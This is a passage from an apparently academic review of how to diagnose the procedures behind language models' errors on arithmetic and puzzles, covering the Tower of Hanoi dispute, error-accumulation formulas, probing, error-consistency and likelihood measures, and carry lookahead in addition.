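But a graph of accuracy against length isn't enough to tell a slip from a bug. If 2% of columns use the faulty step, about 74% of 15-column problems avoid it, so a solver with the bug scores about 74%. Its accuracy falls with length along the same curve as the slipping solver's. As with three-digit subtraction, the researcher has to sort the problems by whether they use the suspect step.

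### The dispute over long puzzles

Researchers argued in 2025 over whether errors on long problems were slips or more serious failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where each answer first broke a rule.

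The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Their performance didn't improve when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

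Independent slips at a constant rate don't explain this collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If its accuracy there was 97%, the same slip rate per move would give 78% on eight disks, and even an accuracy of 90% would give 42%. The model scored close to zero on eight disks.

The position of the first error is harder to interpret. It typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues treat as evidence that models apply their strategies inconsistently. Slips could explain some of this, because if the first error came at move 100 on average, 39% of attempts would fail by move 50 whatever the number of disks. But the researchers ran each puzzle 25 times, and an average over 25 such attempts would typically be off by only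 about 20 moves. If their figures are averages, slips alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 50 moves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was plainly right. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable instances. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer, and say that the models mostly failed from three pairs up. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves.

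Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. He cited a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop listing moves to keep the answer from getting too long. But he estimated that the output limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, and the collapse came well before that. An answer that stopped early would also be correct up to where it stopped, but the simulator found illegal moves early in the sequence.

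When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the procedure, perhaps only by reproducing a standard textbook program, but not that they could carry it out.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 trips, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive, because one pair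 can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The number of steps alone doesn't determine how often a model fails.

Shojaee and colleagues also conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time with sampling on and never with it off. But there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks, so repeated runs with sampling off should be nearly identical, and a score of zero amounts to little more than one failed attempt. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing any single attempt.

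### Errors that build up with length

Raju and Netrapalli offer a different explanation, in which a model can have the right procedure and still go from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy as problems get longer. Their explanation relies on attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the network computes the next one. Adding two long numbers needs only two digits and a carry at each step, so the weights on all other tokens should be zero. Raju and Netrapalli suppose these weights are slightly off, so the irrelevant tokens push the network's internal result away from the ideal one. The network writes a wrong token when the push passes a threshold.

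They assume that the push can go in q directions, which correspond roughly to the wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. In each direction its size follows a normal distribution, whose spread grows in proportion to the length of the problem, c. The accuracy a is the probability that the largest push during the whole answer stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

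Here r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case, with r = 0.0001, to an independent-slip law chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Independent slips | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
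| 25 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

The independent law loses accuracy steadily from the start, while the new formula stays close to 100% and then drops quickly. On very long problems the formula's accuracy falls as 1/c^q, which is eventually slower than the independent law. (The paper's main text gives twice this exponent, but its appendix derives this one.)

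Raju and Netrapalli report that the independent law does not fit their data well, although they don't print a comparison. Their explanation is that slips at different steps aren't independent. The network uses the same slightly wrong parameters for every token, so if these cause errors early in a problem, they keep causing errors later.

They tested the formula on eight tasks: reversing a list, a chain of multiply-and-add steps, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7869. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a total of 203,019 prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. All three models wrote out their working before answering. The formula fitted nearly all 24 combinations of task and model well, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy at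 reversing short lists.

Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, shuffling the disk labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt included an algorithm that needs no planning, in which the position of the last 1 in the binary form of n determines the disk for move n. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and it followed the formula. They take this as evidence that the collapse comes from small random errors accumulating and not from a failure of reasoning.

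The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and reassemble the result. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula.

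This supports their suspicion, but the best-fitting value of q for Pro under the prescribed method was 0.56, and it's hard to see what half a direction for errors would mean. The prescribed method also raised accuracy for the other two models. By the fitted values, the length at which accuracy fell to between 60% and 65% rose from about 16 digits to about 24 for Flash, and from 16 to 32 for DeepSeek-R1. So supplying an algorithm can help, at least with addition, although it didn't in the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested.

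Another experiment gives better evidence about the cause. If models go wrong because they give weight to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that the digit in the hundreds place becomes the coefficient of x². With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Pro model did with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also changes the procedure, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

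Two features of the study limit what it shows about slips. Raju and Netrapalli scored only whether each whole answer was right, and a bug that comes up more often in longer problems would also make accuracy fall with length. A model that mishandled certain carries in long addition, for example, could produce a similar curve. They also found that the formula fits about equally well when errors from different tokens are treated as uncorrelated. They prefer the correlated version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

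The formula also does not predict where in an answer the first error will fall. If errors build up as the text gets longer, they should become more frequent towards the end, but Shojaee and colleagues found first errors in the first fifth of the moves. That may not count against the theory, because the models had often written a lot of working before the first move of their answer. A direct test would be to record where the first error falls in Raju and Netrapalli's tasks and compare that position with the length of everything the model had written up to then.

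### Correct answers inside a network that gives wrong ones

A network that works out the right answer internally but writes a different one seems to have made a slip. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for such cases in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, using three-digit additions such as 652 + 185. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal numbers. The probes read the model's internal numbers at the equals sign, just before it wrote the first digit of its answer.

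The experiment used 800 problems, and the model got about half of them wrong. One set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write and was right about 92% of the time. Another set predicted the correct first digit and was right more than 90% of the time. A probe that could only read the model's own answer would have scored about 50% on this second task. Even if the second set was perfect on the problems the model got right, it must have predicted the correct digit in at least 80% of the cases where the model was about to write a wrong one.

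A probe might do the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues checked whether it could. At the fifth of the model's 26 layers, probes read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could add, they should also have found the correct sum there, but they found it reliably only in the later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had probably computed partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes learned to clean up.

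Finding the right digit in a network's activations doesn't establish that its errors were slips. The digit would be readable if the network followed a correct procedure and failed at the last step. But it would also be readable if the network computed the total both with and without the carry and had a bug in how it applied the carry to the hundreds column, or if it used an ensemble of heuristics in which the rules favouring the right digit were outweighed. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know which sums the model got wrong. If they were mostly sums with a carry from the tens column, the trouble is in the handling of carries. If they were spread evenly over all kinds of sums, slips are more likely. Probes show only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher would have to change those activations and see whether the answer changes.

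Sun and colleagues also trained probes that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's first digit would be wrong. The same probes were right more than 80% of the time on the steps of written solutions to word problems. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps that the probes flagged as doubtful, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. The probes will have missed some errors, but if most errors had been slips that a second try fixes, the model should have corrected far more than 11%.

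## Scoring agreement item by item

After listing candidate procedures and estimating how often the network slips, a researcher still has to decide which candidate fits best. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for a candidate, because a network and a procedure that each get 80 of 100 problems right may have missed the same 20 problems or 20 entirely different ones.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

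Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It starts from c_obs, the share of items on which two systems are either both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two accurate systems will both be right most of the time. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

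c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree. When it is used to compare the errors of two systems, a kappa of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different items.

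For two systems that are both 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose they actually agree on 84 of 100 items:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |

Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The two systems were wrong on the same item three times as often as chance would predict, which cannot be determined from their accuracies alone.

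Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to human observers and to 16 standard image networks. One experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a common network, had an average kappa of 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had one of 0.066. But the two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies to recognise objects.

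They also argue that two systems can only be using the same strategy if they make similar errors, which is true of errors that the strategy causes but not of slips. Two pupils who follow the same correct subtraction procedure, but who each slip on a random 5% of problems, will have a kappa of about 0. A low kappa is therefore evidence against a shared procedure only if most of the errors are not slips. One way to check is to calculate kappa between the network's answers to two wordings of the same problems. If it is only 0.4, even the right candidate is unlikely to score much higher.

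### Unequal accuracy and small tests

Kappa's maximum is lower when the two systems' accuracies differ. A system that is 95% accurate and one that is 60% accurate must disagree on at least 35% of items, so their kappa is at most 0.15. If one system makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. One of the candidates in a diagnosis is always the correct procedure, which makes no errors, so error consistency can't test whether a network follows that procedure but makes occasional mistakes.

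Klein and colleagues interpret kappa by imagining that one system copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and answers independently on the rest. If the two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the fraction copied. In the example above, copying on 50 items gives 50 agreements, and chance gives another 34 on the remaining 50, for the observed total of 84.

Kappa also depends on the difference between the two systems' accuracies. Suppose a network applies a bug 70% of the time when a problem calls for the faulty step, and otherwise answers correctly. If 10% of the problems on a test call for that step, the network's kappa with the pure bug is 0.81. If half of them do, kappa is 0.70, which matches the rate at which the network applies the bug. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that the reference system be right on half of the items, since kappa then equals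 the copied fraction whatever the other system's accuracy. This is easy to arrange when the reference is a candidate procedure, because the researcher chooses the problems.

Their main concern is that researchers had been reporting error consistency without a margin of error. They estimate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of items at random from the original set (so some items appear more than once and others not at all), recalculating kappa, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas is the confidence interval. For the two systems above, with a kappa of 0.5, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7 with 100 items and from about 0.43 to 0.57 with 1,000.

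When Klein and colleagues applied this to an earlier comparison of 52 image networks with people, they confirmed its main finding that people were more consistent with each other than with the networks. But each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They suggest using at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. A capable language model may score far above this range on short subtractions, in which case a researcher would need harder problems before calculating kappa.

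### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Error consistency, like the DINA model, does not take into account what the wrong answers are, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to identify a bug. The bug that changes a zero to a nine and the bug that skips over the zero fail on exactly the same three-digit subtractions, so their kappa is 1 even though they never give the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that fixes this for multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For one question, the agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all questions and then corrects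 for chance with the same formula as kappa. The chance of agreeing on a wrong option is

(1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × 1/(k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k is the number of options.

Suppose the two systems from the table were answering four-option questions and were certain of every answer. CAPA would be 0.54 if they chose the same wrong option as each other on all 12 shared errors, and 0.19 if they chose different wrong options on all 12. Kappa is 0.5 in both cases. Using probabilities also avoids treating a tiny difference as complete disagreement. If one model splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options and another splits it 51% to 49%, their top answers differ but their probabilities are nearly the same.

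A candidate procedure can replace one of the models. It assigns probability 1 to a single answer, so the observed agreement becomes the average probability the network assigns to the candidate's answers. This captures the near misses discussed earlier, where the network answers 177 but assigns a small probability to 277.

However, the formula assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that this is far from true. They collected the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. In a second set, with 71 models and four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%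 expected by chance.

Some of these models were related. But a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for the company and the type of network. The models may have learned from similar texts, or many questions may have one wrong option that is more plausible than the others. Either way, two systems can often give the same wrong answer without using the same procedure.

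### Comparing procedures by likelihood

Kappa and CAPA say how similar two systems are, but a diagnosis has to choose among many candidates. The natural tool is likelihood, the probability that a candidate would have produced the network's actual answers. As in the last section, assume that a network following a procedure gives the procedure's answer with probability 1 − s, where s is the slip rate. Otherwise it gives one of w other answers, each equally likely. If the candidate matches m of the network's n answers, its log-likelihood is

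m ln(1 − s) + (n − m) ln(s/w)

Suppose the slip rate is 0.1 and each of 20 problems has 100 possible wrong answers. A candidate that matches 17 answers has a log-likelihood of −22.5, and one that matches 12 has −56.5. The difference is 34, so the network's answers are about 590 trillion times as probable under the better candidate. Each extra match multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.001, or 900. Problems on which both candidates give the same answer add the same amount to both log-likelihoods, so only diagnostic items affect the comparison.

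The size of the lead depends much more on the assumption of 100 equally likely wrong answers than one might expect:

| Slip rate | Chance that a slip gives this particular wrong answer | Lead from five more matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 100 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 14 |

Raising the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3 barely matters. But if a fifth of all slips produce the same wrong answer, the lead drops from 34 to 19, and the ratio from hundreds of trillions to about 180 million. The evidence from 20 problems would still be overwhelming, but evidence from three or four might not be.

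The researcher therefore has to measure how common each wrong answer is. The bug that changes zero to nine without continuing to borrow always gives an answer that is too large by 100. The researcher can take the network's wrong answers on problems without a zero, where this bug can't apply, and count how many are too large by exactly 100. If one in five are, a match with the bug is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Another estimate comes from other networks' answers to the same problems, as in Kim and colleagues' data. If those networks have the same bug, this estimate will be too high, and the test will understate the evidence for the bug.

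Right answers need their own baseline, because a solver can reach them in many ways. Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, describes pupils who borrow in fraction problems by taking one from the whole number and adding 10 to the numerator. They work out 4 1/5 − 1 3/5 as 3 11/5 − 1 3/5, which gives 2 8/5 instead of 2 3/5. When the denominator is 10, adding 10 is correct, so a right answer on such an item is no evidence against the bug. If a network gets a problem right where the bug predicts an error, treating that answer as a one-in-a-hundred accident would count too heavily against the bug, because a network that departs from a faulty procedure may well use the correct one.

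Tatsuoka identified each pupil's wrong rule with Bayesian decision rules, which can also take account of how common each wrong rule is. For example, in a table of subtraction errors in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989), subtracting the smaller digit from the larger occurs 124 times, and answering 0 whenever the upper digit is 0 occurs 12 times. The more common bug starts with an advantage of ln(124/12), or about 2.3, which is a third of the value of one match in the example above. No one has comparable frequencies for networks, but they hardly matter with a good test.

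Likelihood ranks only the candidates on the list. A candidate that matches 8 of 20 answers beats one that matches 3 by 34 nats of log-likelihood, but with a slip rate of 0.1, the true procedure should match about 18. So the researcher also has to check whether the top candidate fits well enough to be the true procedure.

### A language model against rules and analogies

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of comparison to word formation. English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*, as in *availability* and *selfishness*. A language model might choose between the endings using rules it has learned, or by analogy with similar words it has seen. The researchers tested GPT-J, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile.

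Two existing cognitive models were trained on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule-based model finds patterns that groups of words share, builds increasingly general rules from them, and applies whichever matching rule has been most reliable. The analogy-based model stores every word. Given a new adjective, it adds up its similarity to all stored adjectives that take *-ity*, does the same for *-ness*, and chooses the ending with the higher total. Each model had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence.

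The test items were 200 invented adjectives that do not appear in the Pile, 50 for each of four endings. For each adjective, the researchers used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns. The table shows how often each cognitive model's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
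|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Adjectives in *-able* and *-ish* nearly always take the same ending, so all four versions made identical predictions for them. For *-ive* and *-ous*, where English varies, the version that used analogy and counted every occurrence came closest to GPT-J. For the invented word *pepulative*, for example, the rule-based model had a reliable rule that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so analogy with *manipulative* favours *-ness*, which GPT-J also chose.

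The invented words give only limited support to Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-J does not form all of these nouns by rule. The best analogy model and the best rule model differ by about two words in 50 for *-ous* and about one for *-ive*, and the *-ive* difference was not statistically significant. Because there are only two possible answers, random guessing would match GPT-J about half the time, so even the better model leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained. The comparison also covers only one kind of rule learner.

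Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on real words. In many theories of grammar, people who know a regular rule don't store the words it produces, so it shouldn't matter how often a particular regular noun occurs. The test compared nouns that occur at most 10 times in the Pile with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident in the attested form when the noun was common. This held for all ten adjective endings tested, even those that almost always take *-ness*, such as *-ish* and *-less*. Hofmann and colleagues infer that the model handles none of the ten by rule.

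Greater confidence about common words is good evidence against a network that has rules but no memory of regular words. It is weaker evidence against a network that has learned a rule and memorised many common words, since this network would also be more confident about them. Hofmann and colleagues reply, in effect, that the frequency effect was larger for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete more, as models of analogy predict. But a rule combined with memory might produce the same pattern, because the network would rely more on memory where the rule is less reliable.

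Twenty-two English speakers also chose nouns for the invented adjectives. The analogy model that counted each word once matched people best, with 76% agreement on *-ive* and 64% on *-ous*. GPT-J agreed with people on 63% and 50%, and the more advanced GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. Both language models seem to rely on how often a particular word appeared in their training data, while people rely more on how many different words follow a pattern.

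### Different procedures with the same errors

The strongest general objection to the method is that different procedures can produce the same answers. Statisticians call a hypothesis unidentifiable when no amount of the available kind of data could single it out. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list in quite different ways but always produce the same output. An observer who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which algorithm produced them.

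One reply is that slips can distinguish algorithms that give identical answers when they work perfectly, because the algorithms tend to fail on different problems. Suppose that Quicksort and Mergesort each have a 1% chance of getting any comparison between two items wrong. A simple version of Quicksort needs about as many comparisons as Mergesort to sort 16 shuffled items (51 and 46 on average), so they sort about 60% and 63% of lists correctly. If the list is already in order, this Quicksort needs 120 comparisons and Mergesort only 32, and their accuracies are about 30% and 72%. To use this method, the researcher has to know the steps of each candidate algorithm well enough to predict where slips should be common.

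When two procedures also take the same number of steps on every problem, only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them. Either procedure will do if the goal is only to predict which problems the network gets wrong.

A more practical danger is that researchers take a pattern as proof of one mechanism without testing others that also produce it. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) describes a recent case, in which Jian and Manning studied a small language model, GPT-2, during its training. It began to treat verbs of giving differently from verbs of motion about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish individual verbs within each class. A simple model that only counted words showed the opposite order, so Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstract classes first.

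Houghton and Kapatsinski then simulated learners that memorise what follows each verb separately and do not represent classes. One of them moves smoothly from knowing nothing about a verb to knowing its true pattern, and it showed classes before individual verbs in 85% of 5,400 runs. Another showed either order, depending on how strongly it adjusted to each new observation. The class-first result was partly due to how Jian and Manning had measured the two kinds of learning. A model counted as having learned the classes if it placed verbs consistently closer to their own class than to the other, however small the difference, but it counted as having learned individual verbs only if the differences between them passed a fixed size. Jian and Manning had compared GPT-2 with a memoriser, but a slightly different memoriser would have matched it.

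Mixtures of strategies, like those of the pupils who tinkered during a test, can fit almost any set of answers if a researcher may assign a different procedure to each problem. Likelihood limits this by penalizing the mixture for its flexibility. Suppose one hypothesis is that a network chooses at random among ten procedures, and each of its 20 answers matches exactly one of them. Each answer then has a probability of only about 0.09, and the log-likelihood is −48. A single procedure that matches 18 of the 20 answers, with a slip rate of 0.1, scores −16, so it is strongly favored even though the mixture accounts for every answer.

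A mixture can also legitimately score higher than a single procedure. If 12 of 20 answers match one procedure and the other 8 match another, a mixture with weights of 60% and 40% scores −16, while the better single procedure scores −57. Likelihood can't penalise a researcher for deciding, after seeing the answers, which procedure applies to which kind of problem, so the researcher has to state that rule beforehand or test it on new problems.

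A large library of candidate bugs also makes lucky matches more likely. Brown and VanLehn's 89 bugs and all their pairs make about 4,000 candidates. If a wrong candidate has a 1 in 100 chance of matching any one wrong answer, the chance that any of them matches three by luck is at most 0.4%. But if the chance is 1 in 5, because the network's errors tend to take a few common forms, about 32 of the 4,000 should match all three. An automatic search through a million short programs would find about one lucky match in the first case and about 8,000 in the second.

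Testing the winning candidate on problems that weren't used to choose it helps show whether it won by luck. If a lucky candidate has a 1 in 5 chance of matching the network's answer on each problem, it should match about 4 of the answers on 20 such problems, while the true procedure should match about 18.

But the new problems must distinguish between the candidate procedures. On two-column problems, always borrowing from the leftmost column gives the same answers as the correct procedure, so a researcher who fitted that rule to such problems could test it on a thousand more without learning which procedure the network uses. After each round of fitting, the researcher should therefore find problems on which the remaining candidates disagree and record what each one predicts before running the network.

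## Arithmetic errors that a specified procedure predicts

Researchers have specified a few procedures that predict where a language model's arithmetic goes wrong. None of them reproduces every answer a model gives, whereas BUGGY's bugs did so for some children. It therefore matters how many of the errors each procedure explains and what the remaining errors look like.

### Looking one column ahead

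Carries in addition cause the same trouble as borrows for a model that writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 because a carry starts in the ones column and passes through the tens.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models predict a carry by looking only at the column immediately to the right. If the two digits in that column sum to 8 or less, it cannot produce a carry. If they sum to 10 or more, it must. If they sum to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, and the rule picks "carry" or "no carry" at random.

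The rule gets 147 + 293 = 440 right. The tens digits add to 4 + 9 = 13, which produces a carry regardless of the ones column, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The rule can fail on 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add to 4 + 5 = 9, so the rule writes the first digit as 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often two small models, which write one digit per token, got the first digit right.

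| Kind of sum | Example | Tens column adds up to | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 8 or less | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 8 or less | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 10 or more | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 9 | 77% | 81% |
| No carry | 256 + 142 | 9 | 71% | 86% |

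Nearly all the errors were in the two kinds of sum where following the rule requires a guess. This is strong evidence that the models have trouble with carries that start two columns away. But the models did much better on these sums than a coin flip would.

Mistral and Gemma also did better than any solver that looks only one column ahead. Such a solver can't distinguish 246 + 155 from 246 + 152, because the hundreds and tens digits are the same, although the first answer begins with a 4 and the second with a 3. Guessing a carry more often would raise its accuracy on one kind of sum and lower it equally on the other, so the two accuracies should add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must have some information about the ones column when they write the first digit.

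Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models ignore the ones column, partly because of a probing experiment. While the models were writing the first digit, probes could read the last digit of the answer from their internal numbers less than 24% of the time. But chance is 10%, and a model could roughly estimate whether the ones column carries without computing the last digit. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to the pattern in the table. A few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, control the carry, and each handles carries of different lengths.

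Overall accuracy is another check on the rule. The rule should get the first digit right about 95% of the time, because it fails half the time when the column total is 9, and two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% because they treat the 19 possible totals as equally common. On 5,000 random sums, Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%. A later version of the paper tested two newer models, and the larger one, Gemma 2 9B, scored 98.8%, higher than either estimate.

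Based on the error rates in the table, sums with a tens total of 9 should cause first-digit errors in about 2.6% of random sums for Mistral and 1.6% for Gemma. The actual rates were 5.4% and 2.9%, so the rule's hard cases seem to account for only about half of the first-digit errors. The rest are puzzling, because the models made almost no first-digit errors on the 300 easy sums.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

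The lookahead rule falls short of Brown and VanLehn's standard because it often mispredicts the later digits of wrong answers. If a model wrongly starts its answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, the rule predicts 301, because the tens and ones digits of the correct answer, 401, are easy to get right. Baeumel and colleagues found that models tend to write 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, the rule predicts 498 when a model wrongly starts with a 4, but models tend to write 400. In both cases the later digits bring the answer closer to the correct total, as if the model also had a rough estimate of that total. A better rule would need a second step that chooses the remaining digits to fit the estimate.

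The rule becomes less accurate as more numbers are added, since the carry can then be larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the ones column can contribute anything from 0 to 3. The tens column can then carry 2 or 3, which makes the first digit 8 or 9. The correct answer is 901. With random digits, the carry is ambiguous in 10% of sums of two numbers, 30% of sums of four and 90% of sums of ten. Guessing in those cases should give the rule an accuracy of about 95%, 85% and 55%.

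The first-digit accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models fell at about the rate that Baeumel and colleagues had calculated, and somewhat faster with eight or more numbers. The researchers describe the rule as an upper bound on what the models can do. But a solver that looks only one column ahead could beat the rule by choosing the likelier carry instead of flipping a coin. When adding four numbers, it would get the first digit right about 95% of the time instead of 85%. The rule therefore describes how poorly the models guess the carry as well as how far ahead they look.

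Llama 3 8B writes up to three digits as one token, and it made no first-digit errors on the hard three-digit sums. On six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens, its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when a carry started in the tens column and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. There was no such drop when the carry started in the hundreds.

All of these models are small by current standards, and none had been trained as a chat assistant. Larger models might look further ahead, but they still have this problem. *AI-rithmetic*, a 2026 study, found that misplaced digits and wrong carries in columns adding up to 9 or 10 cause most of the addition errors of several frontier models.

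### Errors in a single digit

If a model stored numbers as quantities and calculated with a little noise, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, typical errors would be 831 and 834. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small language model on binary addition and multiplication and concluded that it converted the numbers to quantities, computed with those, and converted the result back to digits.

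Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a different pattern in Llama 3 8B. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct total was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which was often not the last one. Wrong answers chosen at random from 0 to 999 would have only one wrong digit about 3% of the time, because only 27 of those numbers differ from a given number in exactly one digit. GPT-4o, a much larger model, made the same kind of error when it added 15 numbers.

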